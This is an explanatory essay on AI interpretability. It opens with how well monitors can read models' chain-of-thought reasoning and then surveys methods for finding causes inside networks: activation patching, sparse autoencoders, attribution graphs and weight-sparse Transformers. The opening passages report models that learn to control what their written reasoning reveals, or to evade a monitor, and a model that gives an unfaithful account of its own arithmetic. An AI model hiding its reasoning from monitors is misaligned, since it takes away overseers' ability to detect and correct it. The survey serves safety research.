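Defenders of written reasoning reply that the hint experiments test the wrong kind of case. A model can copy a hinted answer without working anything out, so it doesn't need to write about the hint. But a Transformer uses a fixed number of layers for each token, which limits how many steps it can do in a row before it produces text. If a hard problem needs more steps than that, the model must write intermediate results into the text and read them back, so a person can read them too.

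*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses hard tasks that a model manages to solve to measure whether a person can follow the model's written reasoning (legibility) and whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed (coverage). The paper treats both as separate from faithfulness. A monitor looking for a dangerous plan may find it if the plan's main steps are in the text, even if the text omits some of what influenced the model.

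OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that reading a model's chain of thought can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than watching only its actions and outputs, and that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor.

The reply is sound for the steps of a long calculation or plan, but it doesn't cover every cause people ask about. A tendency to agree with the user, or a bias about someone's profession, can change an answer without any intermediate steps. A model could write out every line of a difficult argument and still omit the reason it argued for that side.

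Recent evidence also narrows the range of tasks the reply applies to. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that models can do more without written reasoning as their perplexity falls. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss on text, so the loss of 1.94 predicted for Chinchilla is a perplexity of about 7.

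Developers deliberately lower the loss, using scaling laws as a guide. If Wang and colleagues are right, this ordinary way of improving models also reduces the number of tasks for which they need written reasoning. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation between lower loss and the ability to do tasks without written reasoning. draganover calls on leading developers to publish their models' perplexities, along with how long a task the models can complete without written reasoning.

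Wang and colleagues found that some changes of architecture have the same effect. The looped Transformer may be one such change. It sends data through the same layers several times before producing a token, so it can do more steps without writing them down. draganover cites a press report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra works this way. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, based on the UK AI Security Institute's tests of unreleased models.

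Even when a model has to write out its reasoning, it may be able to choose what that reasoning reveals. Wang and colleagues call this controllability, and found that training by reward or on text from other models can increase it. They describe controllability and the ability to work without written reasoning as imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model, but expect monitoring to become harder as models improve. However, Cheng noted in October 2026 that the older Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its reasoning than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test didn't exist yet.

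Developers may be able to reverse some of the loss. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning that helps predict the model's own output. This stage doesn't use a monitor, so the model doesn't learn to evade one. It improved monitoring in all three models they tested. Earlier training had made these models' reasoning less useful, for example by compressing it or by teaching the model to evade a monitor.

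However, reasoning can help predict an answer without including its cause. A falling barometer helps predict a storm but doesn't cause it. Similarly, a chain of thought that argues for option (A) makes it easy to predict that the model will choose (A), even if the real cause is that (A) was the answer to every example in the prompt.

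## How do researchers look for causes inside a network?

A model's written reasoning can leave out what caused an answer, but any cause in the input must have acted through the model's activations. Researchers with access to the activations can record them, change them and run the model again. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers explain a network's behaviour in terms of its internal parts and test the explanation by changing those parts.

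Barez and colleagues recount that, before the field had this name, researchers in 2015 and 2016 examined single neurons (a network's units) and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or negation. Others trained small classifiers to read properties such as sentence length from a layer's activations. These studies showed what information the activations contain. But a network may never use some of that information, so researchers have to change an activation to find out whether it matters.

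### Copying an activation between two runs

A common way to do this is activation patching. It needs two inputs that differ in one respect and lead to different outputs. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used pairs such as "The parents", which "are" should follow, and "The parent", which "is" should follow. With such a pair, patching works like this:

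1. Run the model on the clean input, "The parents", and save its activations.
2. Run it on the altered input, "The parent", and note the output.
3. Run the altered input again, but replace one activation with its saved value from the clean run, and let the rest of the computation continue from there.
4. Measure how far the output has moved back towards the clean one.

The output has to be a single number. A language model gives every possible next token a score, so researchers often use the score for "are" minus the score for "is". Then

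share restored = (patched output − altered output) / (clean output − altered output).

Suppose a model's output is 3a + 0.5b, where a and b are two activations. Both are 1 in the clean run, which gives an output of 3.5, and both are 0 in the altered run, which gives 0. Patching the clean value of a into the altered run raises the output to 3, which restores 3/3.5, or 86%, of the difference. Patching b instead raises it to 0.5 and restores 14%. Activation a therefore accounts for most of the difference between the two runs.

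These shares add up to 100% only because the model adds the effects of a and b. In the earlier example of two switches, suppose both are on in the clean run and off in the altered run. Patching one switch restores 0% of the output in the model that needs both and 100% in the model that needs either. The Shapley credits were ½ in both models, so patching reveals a difference that the credits don't show.

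A part can be essential and still have a share of 0%, though. In the model that needs both switches, restoring one by itself isn't enough to bring the output back. Patching in the opposite direction shows that each switch is essential. Copying one switch's "off" value into the clean run is the same as turning that switch off, which changes the output only in the model that needs both. Copying a clean value into the altered run tests whether a part is sufficient to restore the output, and copying an altered value into the clean run tests whether it is necessary.

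Researchers can also test a circuit, a set of connected parts inside a network that carries out one piece of a computation. To test a proposed circuit, Arora and colleagues left it working and set every other neuron to its average activation over many inputs. Setting those neurons to zero instead can create combinations of activations that never occur in ordinary use. They then calculated what share of the output remained. In Llama 3.1 8B, an openly published language model with about 8 billion weights, roughly 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the difference in output between singular and plural verbs. Disabling only those neurons removed nearly all of that difference.

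Patching every neuron separately would take far too many runs. Arora and colleagues therefore used gradients to estimate each neuron's effect, then tested the neurons with the largest estimates on the original model. These estimates may be inaccurate for large changes, but the researchers used them only to choose which neurons to test.

### More concepts than neurons

Knowing that a neuron restores 30% of an output explains little unless researchers also know what the neuron represents. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding* compares neurons to letters of the alphabet, which mostly mean nothing until combined into words.

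According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally. Suppose a network has only two activations in which to record three features, and gives each feature its own pair of values:

| Feature present | Activation 1 | Activation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
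| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer can check for a feature by multiplying the two activations by that feature's values, adding the results and replacing any negative sum with zero. When only A is present, this correctly gives 1 for A and 0 for B and C. When A and B are both present, their values add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the check gives 0.5 for both A and B. With all three present, the values cancel out and every check gives 0. This works well if the features rarely occur together, which is plausible for language, since most topics are absent from most sentences. But activation 1, viewed alone, responds to all three features.

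A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this mixing by rewriting the activations as a few active features from a large list. One part of it turns the activations x into feature strengths f, none of them negative, and another part uses f to build a copy x̂ of the original activations. A typical loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …).

The first term is the squared error of the copy. The second is a penalty, scaled by λ, for using more features than necessary. In the example, a well-trained autoencoder would turn (−0.5, 0.87) into (0, 1, 0), which means "B and nothing else". Training doesn't label the features, so researchers work out what each one means afterwards by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

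Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, applied the method to a one-layer language model in October 2023 and to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in May 2024, according to the list of papers in its *Transformer Circuits Thread*. The researchers found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one that was active when users asked about the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified it, the model mentioned the bridge in response to almost any query. Because this was an intervention, the result shows that the feature can affect what the model writes.

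That kind of test is necessary because a sparse autoencoder also learns from an outcome judgement. Its loss rewards accurate copies of the network's activations that use few features, but it doesn't measure whether the network uses those features to compute anything. Arora and colleagues also challenge the need for such features, because they found circuits of plain neurons that were as small as circuits of features.

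In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) point out that a neuron's activation reflects what the neuron responds to, not how it affects the output. A very active neuron can make the output less likely or have no effect on it. They therefore estimated how much each neuron contributed to the output and trained a sparse autoencoder on those contributions instead of on the activations.

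They tested this on ResNet-50, the image classifier from the underspecification experiments. For the class "black widow", they found the two groups of contributions most closely associated with the label and disabled the 2% of channels that mattered most in those groups. (A channel is a set of neurons that detect the same pattern in different parts of the image.) Accuracy on black widows dropped sharply, while accuracy on other classes barely changed. Across many classes, they could disable the chosen class by removing fewer channels when they used groups based on contributions rather than activations.

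### A network that adds on a circle

Researchers have explained a few very small networks almost completely. In a well-known case, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer Transformer that adds numbers modulo 113. This is arithmetic on a clock with 113 hours, where 0 comes after 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

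The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

Nanda and colleagues worked out that the network had learned to add by rotation. It turns each number into an angle, as if setting the hand of a clock, and adding two numbers then means adding their angles. The wrapping from 112 to 0 needs no extra step, because a hand that passes the top of the clock simply continues round. For a number a the angle is wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. The network stores the cosine and sine of wa and wb, and combines them using the identities

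cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

Its last weights then give every candidate answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).

The score is 1 when c is the right answer and lower for every other candidate. With a single value of k, some wrong answers score almost as high. If k is 14, a candidate that is 8 too high scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 is 112, so the hand ends up one step short of the correct position. The network avoids this by using five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and the candidate that is 8 too high scores about 1.4.

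The evidence for this explanation comes partly from the network's weights and activations. Through the final weights, the output depends almost entirely on ten combinations of activations, a cosine and a sine for each of five values of k. The formulas for cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) account for between 93% and 98% of the variation in these combinations. In 433 of the 512 individual neurons, formulas that use a single value of k explain over 85% of the variation.

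Interventions provide stronger evidence. When Nanda and colleagues removed the ten combinations, the loss rose from almost zero to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from treating all 113 answers as equally likely. When they kept the ten combinations and removed everything else the final weights could read, the loss fell by half. They also replaced the activations of the 433 neurons with values from the formulas, which raised the loss by 3% and didn't affect accuracy. The rotation method was therefore both necessary and sufficient for the network's answers, and the rest of the network's computation slightly increased the loss.

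Once they understood the finished network, the researchers went back to saved copies from earlier in training. They measured each copy's loss with only the five values of k available (the restricted loss) and its loss on the training pairs with those values removed (the excluded loss).

For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs and did not use rotation. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the test loss stayed flat, but the restricted loss began to fall and the excluded loss rose. The network was starting to use rotation for pairs it had previously answered from memory. The test loss dropped suddenly between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, as weight decay removed the memorised answers. A developer who looked only at test results would have seen no difference between the network after 2,000 passes and after 9,000, although it had built most of its method in between.

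This was a small success on an artificial task, and it took a lot of manual work. The new measures depend on knowing which values of k the finished network uses, so nobody could have followed them during the original training run. Nanda and colleagues say they can't predict when such a jump will happen. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes later work in which Transformers trained on this task learned one of two different methods, which researchers named "Clock" and "Pizza". The task and the score aren't enough to tell which method a network uses.

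### From Dallas to Austin

Nobody has explained a large language model this completely. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried only to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, produced particular answers.

The researchers first trained a replacement model, in which 30 million features take the place of the original neurons. These features have to reproduce what the original layers compute, whereas a sparse autoencoder only has to copy activations. The match is imperfect, so for each prompt the researchers add correction terms that make up the difference. Nobody can interpret these terms, and their size gives some idea of how much the explanation is missing.

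For each prompt, the researchers then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others in producing the answer. They delete the less important features and group related ones by hand. *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper, describes the method. Because the graph describes the replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers test it by changing activations in the original.

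One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answered "Austin". The graph contained two routes to this answer. In one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". The other was a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, consistent with a memorised link.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by suppressing one group of features at a time. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital stayed about the same, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave an answer that wasn't a capital.

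The researchers then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the model's features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Dallas was still in the prompt, so a memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain the new answer. The experiment shows that the model can use the state to get its answer, but not how much the memorised link contributed to the original answer.

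Arora and colleagues found a similar two-step route in Llama 3.1 8B by studying its neurons directly, without a replacement model. Small groups of neurons represented steps such as going from a city to its state, and changing them changed the answer. Finding the same kind of route in another company's model, with another method, makes it less likely that the earlier route was an artifact of the replacement model.

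The graphs can also reveal causes that nobody would find in the text. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it wrote the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model end the line with "habit" and change some of the earlier words in that line to fit. The researchers also inserted features for a chosen last word in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the replacement model lacks some of the features.

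### Two accounts of 36 + 59

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how the model adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimates the sum at around 92. Another group finds the last digit, using what amounts to a memorised table in which numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. The model answers 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

When they asked the model how it had got this answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph for this longer conversation contained the same estimating and last-digit features. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process. If so, its plausible but unfaithful explanation needn't involve any attempt to deceive.

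The features from the memorised table were also active in unexpected contexts. The one for 6 and 9 was active in a list of academic references, where the model was about to give the year of an article in volume 36 of a journal. The journal's numbering started from 1959, so the year was 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. The model uses the same feature for sums and for dates, which tests on arithmetic questions alone would not have shown.

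These examples are the successful cases. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. They describe their examples as proof that certain mechanisms exist, but can't guarantee that the same ones operate elsewhere. Another graph might also fit the same behaviour equally well.

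One known gap is that the graphs don't explain attention, which moves information between tokens. They take the original model's attention patterns as given. When the model had to give the opposite of "small" in French, an important step changed where the model attended, so the graph missed it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to also explain attention patterns.

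The graphs also take time to interpret. In its summary of the research, Anthropic says a person needs a few hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of only tens of words. In July 2026 the company released a faster tool, the Jacobian lens, which uses a model's activations to identify words that the model hasn't written. *Anthropic's New Paper* (2026) describes a test in which a model answered questions about search results that the researchers had faked. Its answers were fluent and objective in tone, so someone reading only the text had little reason to look further.

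According to The Next Web's *Anthropic built a tool that reads Claude's unspoken thoughts*, the lens can identify only concepts that the model's vocabulary has a single word for, and Anthropic accepts that it can miss well-practised behaviour. Tom McGrath, chief scientist at the interpretability company Goodfire, called it "a flashlight rather than an overhead lamp". Reading a word from the activations doesn't show that the word affected the answer, so researchers still need to intervene to find out.

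### Training networks with few connections

All of these methods try to untangle a network after training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to train networks that were less tangled from the start. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest networks, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. Ordinary networks are dense, meaning that nearly all their weights are nonzero.

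The networks learned from Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the network must choose between two possible next tokens, then searched for the smallest circuit that could still do each one. As in the verb experiments, they fixed everything outside the circuit at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse networks were about a sixteenth the size of those in dense networks with the same overall loss.

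In one task, the network must close a quotation with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. The complete circuit for this task has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Ten layers later, an attention head (a component that copies information from earlier tokens) uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies its type from the second. The network can still do the task when researchers disable everything outside the circuit, but it fails when they disable the circuit itself.

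The researchers used a network's circuit for closing Python lists to predict that it would misjudge nesting in long lists. Python marks a list with square brackets, so a list inside another list needs two closing brackets. The network estimates the depth of nesting by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far. Among 10 tokens, two opening brackets give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. But in a nested list of 100 tokens, two opening brackets give an average of only 0.02, which is lower than the average for the short list with one bracket.

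Gao and colleagues therefore expected the network to treat long nested lists as if they weren't nested, and it did. Dense networks of similar ability made the same mistake. The researchers also expected unmatched brackets in an earlier comment to make the network close a simple list twice, and they did. These predictions answer "what if things had been different" questions about inputs nobody had tried. A tester might have found the faults by chance, but the researchers could tell from the circuit which inputs to try and why the network would fail on them.

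OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) calls the approach "a very ambitious bet". Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense ones of comparable ability. For a network of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits simpler but the network less capable. Larger networks can improve on both counts, but the researchers had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse networks ever to match leading models. They chose the three circuits they explained by hand because these looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

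Researchers can also use a sparse network to explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse network together with "bridges", which convert its activations into those of a dense network and back. They changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark, converted that change into a change in the dense network's activations, and applied it. The dense network became much more likely to write a single quotation mark where a double one belonged. A second experiment, on colons in Python code, had a weaker effect. The researchers describe these results as preliminary.

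### Explaining the weights themselves

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether researchers can understand the individual weights of a sparse network without first choosing a task to study. They set one weight to zero and recorded where in a body of text the network's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short program to pick out such places, for instance words near "shouted" or "called".

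To test a program, the researchers turned the weight back on only at the places the program picked out. To pass, this had to undo at least 75% of the damage, while turning the weight on everywhere else could undo no more than 25%. The program could also pick out no more than half of the text. The table gives the share of nonzero weights that passed, first on the text used to write the program and then reliably across ten new pieces of text.

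| Network | Passed on the original text | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code by Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Dense, trained on general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The sparse networks do much better, but most of their nonzero weights still have no reliable description. The drop between the columns shows that a description can easily fit the examples it was based on but fail on others. Even a program that passes explains only the conditions under which a weight matters, not what the weight does.

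The dense results suggest that single weights are the wrong unit to study in ordinary networks. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) looks for better units by splitting a trained network's weights into simpler pieces that add up to the original weights. The network should need only a few of these pieces for any one input. For example, if a layer computes 2p + 3q from two inputs, p and q, its weights could split into one piece that computes 2p and another that computes 3q. When q is 0, the network doesn't need the second piece.

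A poor split could include a piece that adds 5p and another that subtracts 5p. Removing both changes nothing, so both would look unnecessary, but removing only one would change the output. To guard against this, Bushnaq and colleagues search during training for the combination of supposedly unnecessary pieces whose removal changes the output most, then adjust the split to reduce that change. This is a harder test than removing all the unnecessary pieces at once or removing them at random.

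The method also works on attention layers. Many of the pieces it finds there are shared between several attention heads, which may be one reason single heads have been hard to explain. The researchers traced circuits for choosing between pronouns such as "his" and "her" and for closing brackets, and used what they learned to edit by hand how the network predicts words about emotion. Their network has four layers and 67 million weights, about a thousandth as many as Chinchilla.

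## How complete and how reliable are the internal explanations?

Researchers have explained a few tiny networks almost completely, but they have explained only fragments of large language models, such as how a model gets from "Dallas" to "Austin". *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay published in October 2026 by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that people can read most neurons directly. Many researchers had thought that networks mix concepts so thoroughly that they must be untangled before anyone can study them. Cammarata attributes the apparent tangle to weak tools and to design faults in early networks, and he calls the essay a working hypothesis.

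### The neuron for cats and cars

The most famous evidence for tangling was a neuron in InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata had co-written *Zoom In* (2020), a paper on circuits in this network that helped establish the old view.

Researchers had studied such neurons with feature visualisation, which uses gradients to change an image, rather than the weights, until it activates a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. The Chinese technology journalist 高 (2026) explains in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* that the training photographs included so many cats and dogs that the procedure tended to add whiskers and fur to its images, whatever the neuron detected.

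Cammarata's team generated artificial images whose activations stayed closer to those that real photographs produce, and also looked for images that suppressed the neuron. They concluded that it detects V shapes, including a fox's pointed face, a flame and the jets of water from a fireboat, and that round objects suppress it. A shared shape found afterwards would be weak evidence by itself, because any two pictures have something in common. The flames and fireboats make the V-shape explanation more convincing, because we wouldn't expect a neuron for cats and cars to respond to them.

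*Zoom In* also described a circuit in which a signal for cars seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. The paper suggested that the network was storing the signal there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit like it. He says his team traced the circuit with gradients and ablations and found that the "dog" neurons detect anything symmetrical that faces the camera, including a car seen from the front.

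Cammarata then retrained InceptionV1 with more recent design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer. In the new network, he reports, 99 to 100% are easy to interpret. Since only the design changed, the old design was partly why the original neurons were so hard to interpret.

Cammarata also tested superposition, the idea that a network packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons when it has too few neurons to represent them separately. If this were right, neurons in smaller networks should mix more unrelated concepts. He trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the small ones covered broader concepts instead. A small network might have one neuron for cars where a large one has several, each for a different kind of car. In a harsher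 test, the team cut one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. They could interpret all ten neurons, and one had taken over the work of ten separate detectors for curves at different angles.

These results depend on a person's judgement of whether a set of images belongs together. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining oddities to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron comes to respond to more things in small steps. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". But a long enough chain of small steps can connect almost any two things, so a list of what a neuron responds to can't show that it developed this way. Watching the neuron during training is better evidence, and Cammarata says the pattern holds wherever he has looked.

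### Describing the neurons of a language model

In many current language models, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata calls each direction a pole. He estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B, an openly published model, have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of a model's neurons, even by its most generous measure.

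Cammarata calls the new figures preliminary and says they depend on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Whether it has one job or several related ones depends on whether researchers count its weak responses.

His colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) carried out a more systematic study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token to a few of its many specialised sub-networks, called experts. For every token, they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero. This raised the loss by 2.9%, which they consider modest. However, the predicted losses of Gopher and the clearly better Chinchilla differ by about as much, so the weak activations probably matter for something.

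Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a short description of each. Another model then used the descriptions in three tests:

- It predicted whether a passage would activate the neuron, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text.
- It estimated the neuron's strong activations token by token. Using these estimates in place of the real values undid 73% of the damage from disabling the neuron, as a share of the most that anyone could undo.
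- It wrote passages that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is the least impressive result because random text is rarely on the neuron's topic. A description as loose as "American places" might pass as correct for a neuron that responds only to Colorado. A wrong description makes it much harder to write record-breaking passages. The researchers accept that some neurons combine unrelated roles.

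Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by studying how neurons affect a model's output. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in a version of Llama 3.1 8B makes the model more likely to write "John" in two seemingly unrelated contexts, text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and text about the author of the fourth Gospel. An existing automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John, so it leaves out the neuron's main effect on the output.

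### How 90% and 0.01% can both be right

Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises reactions to Cammarata's essay collected by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and thought the essay misled the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who led the study of the network that adds on a circle, found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture significantly.

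The estimates of 90% and 0.01% are compatible because they measure different things. Cammarata's figure is the share of neuron poles whose main job a person can name. Hilton's is a judgement about how much of the model's computation anyone can explain. Similarly, an engineer could have a perfect one-line description of every logic gate in a computer chip, such as "on when both inputs are on", without knowing what program the chip is running.

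Models also use a very large number of neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families that don't use a mixture-of-experts design, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1.

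Explaining a single token would require reading 286,000 neuron descriptions, which would take more than three days at one per second. Those descriptions would still leave out how the neurons affect one another, and 286,000 neurons can form about 41 billion pairs. Newsroom America reports that Cammarata considers it an open question how much combinations of neurons matter and thinks some readers have taken his claims too far.

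inneratom-ai also questions how few neurons the Goodfire model really uses. Tigges and colleagues kept 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts, but they left alone another expert that processes every token. Counting that one, the share they kept was about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together would bring it down to 12% for the same rise in loss.

Explaining a narrow behavior takes far fewer neurons. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 to account for a model's choice between singular and plural verbs, because they were explaining one difference between two outputs rather than everything the model predicts. Even when many neurons are involved, their labels can help. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact.

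Researchers have no agreed way to measure what share of a model they understand. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that they don't yet have a clear account of what counts as a computation or a circuit in a network. Without one, they can't count how many there are or how many they have explained, so Hilton's figure is best taken as a rough indication of scale.

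Some researchers have stopped aiming for complete explanations. Nanda and his colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to practical safety problems on which they could measure progress.

### Testing two explanations of one network

An explanation can also cover everything a network does and still be wrong. Suppose a network has to answer "yes" when exactly one of two switches is on, a function called XOR. It computes two activations, u and v, and each equals the number of switches that are on. Its output is

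u − 2 × max(0, v − 1),

and an output above ½ counts as "yes". With no switches on, the output is 0. With one on it is 1, and with both on it is 2 − 2 = 0, so the network is always right.

Here are two possible explanations of how the network works. In both, it answers "yes" when exactly one of the two switches is on.

| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| What u records | Whether at least one switch is on | Whether both are on |
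| What v records | Whether both are on | Whether at least one switch is on |
| Predicted answer when u = 1 and v = 2 | No | Yes |
| Correct predictions for the nine combinations of u and v | 9 | 3 |

The two explanations make the same predictions for every setting of the switches, because u and v are equal whenever the network runs normally. Researchers can test which explanation is right with an interchange intervention, which is a form of patching. They run the network with one switch on, but replace v with its value from a run with both on. The network now has u = 1 and v = 2 and outputs −1, which means "no". Only explanation A predicts this output.

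An explanation's interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which its answer matches the network's. Explanation A scores 100%. Researchers call an algorithm a causal abstraction of a network if every intervention on the algorithm has the same effect as the matching intervention on the network. This demanding standard closely follows Woodward's account of explanation.

### When several explanations pass

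Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether tests of this kind rule out all but one explanation. They trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping the networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network, with two hidden layers of three units each, computed XOR perfectly.

The researchers tried the field's two main strategies. One is to look for a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then work out what its parts mean. This produced many error-free circuits, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. The other is to start with a candidate algorithm and search the activations for it. The researchers tried two algorithms for XOR. Both achieved a perfect interchange score, and each fitted the network in more than one place.

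A network with redundant parts can contain several circuits that each reproduce its behavior. Suppose a network computes XOR twice by different methods in separate groups of units, averages the results, and counts anything above ¼ as "yes". If researchers disable either group, the average is still ½ whenever the right answer is "yes", so the remaining group is enough to produce the right answer. A search that stops at the first working circuit would find only one of the two methods.

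Testing a circuit in isolation can miss an equally good substitute elsewhere in the network. Disabling the circuit as well would reveal the substitute, because the network would still give correct answers. Arora and colleagues ran both tests on their verb circuits and found no sign of such a substitute.

Philosophers of science often accept several explanations of one event when the explanations serve different purposes or describe the event at different levels of detail. Méloux and colleagues point out that this doesn't resolve the conflict between their explanations, because they held both the purpose and the kind of simplification fixed. By their definition, explanations also conflict if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. This can be harmless, since a value that passes through two layers can be found in either. Explanations that describe different algorithms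 are a more serious problem for anyone who wants to know how the network reaches its answers.

It is hard to know how far the result applies to large models. A larger network has more places where a competing explanation could fit, but that explanation would also have to account for much more behaviour.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

In the switch example, activations were simple to interpret because v = 2 meant that both switches were on. In a real network, information about one variable may be spread over thousands of neurons. Researchers therefore search for a map that converts a layer's activations into a new set of numbers, some of which stand for the variable. They swap those numbers between two runs, convert the result back into activations and run the rest of the network.

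Most researchers allow only linear maps, in which each new number is a weighted sum of the old ones. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this limit. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, a flexible enough nonlinear map can perfectly match any network to any algorithm that gives the same outputs.

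One of the assumptions is that different inputs always produce different activations. The activations then identify the input, so a map with no restrictions can use them to calculate whatever variable the algorithm needs. Researchers would then mistakenly attribute the map's calculations to the network.

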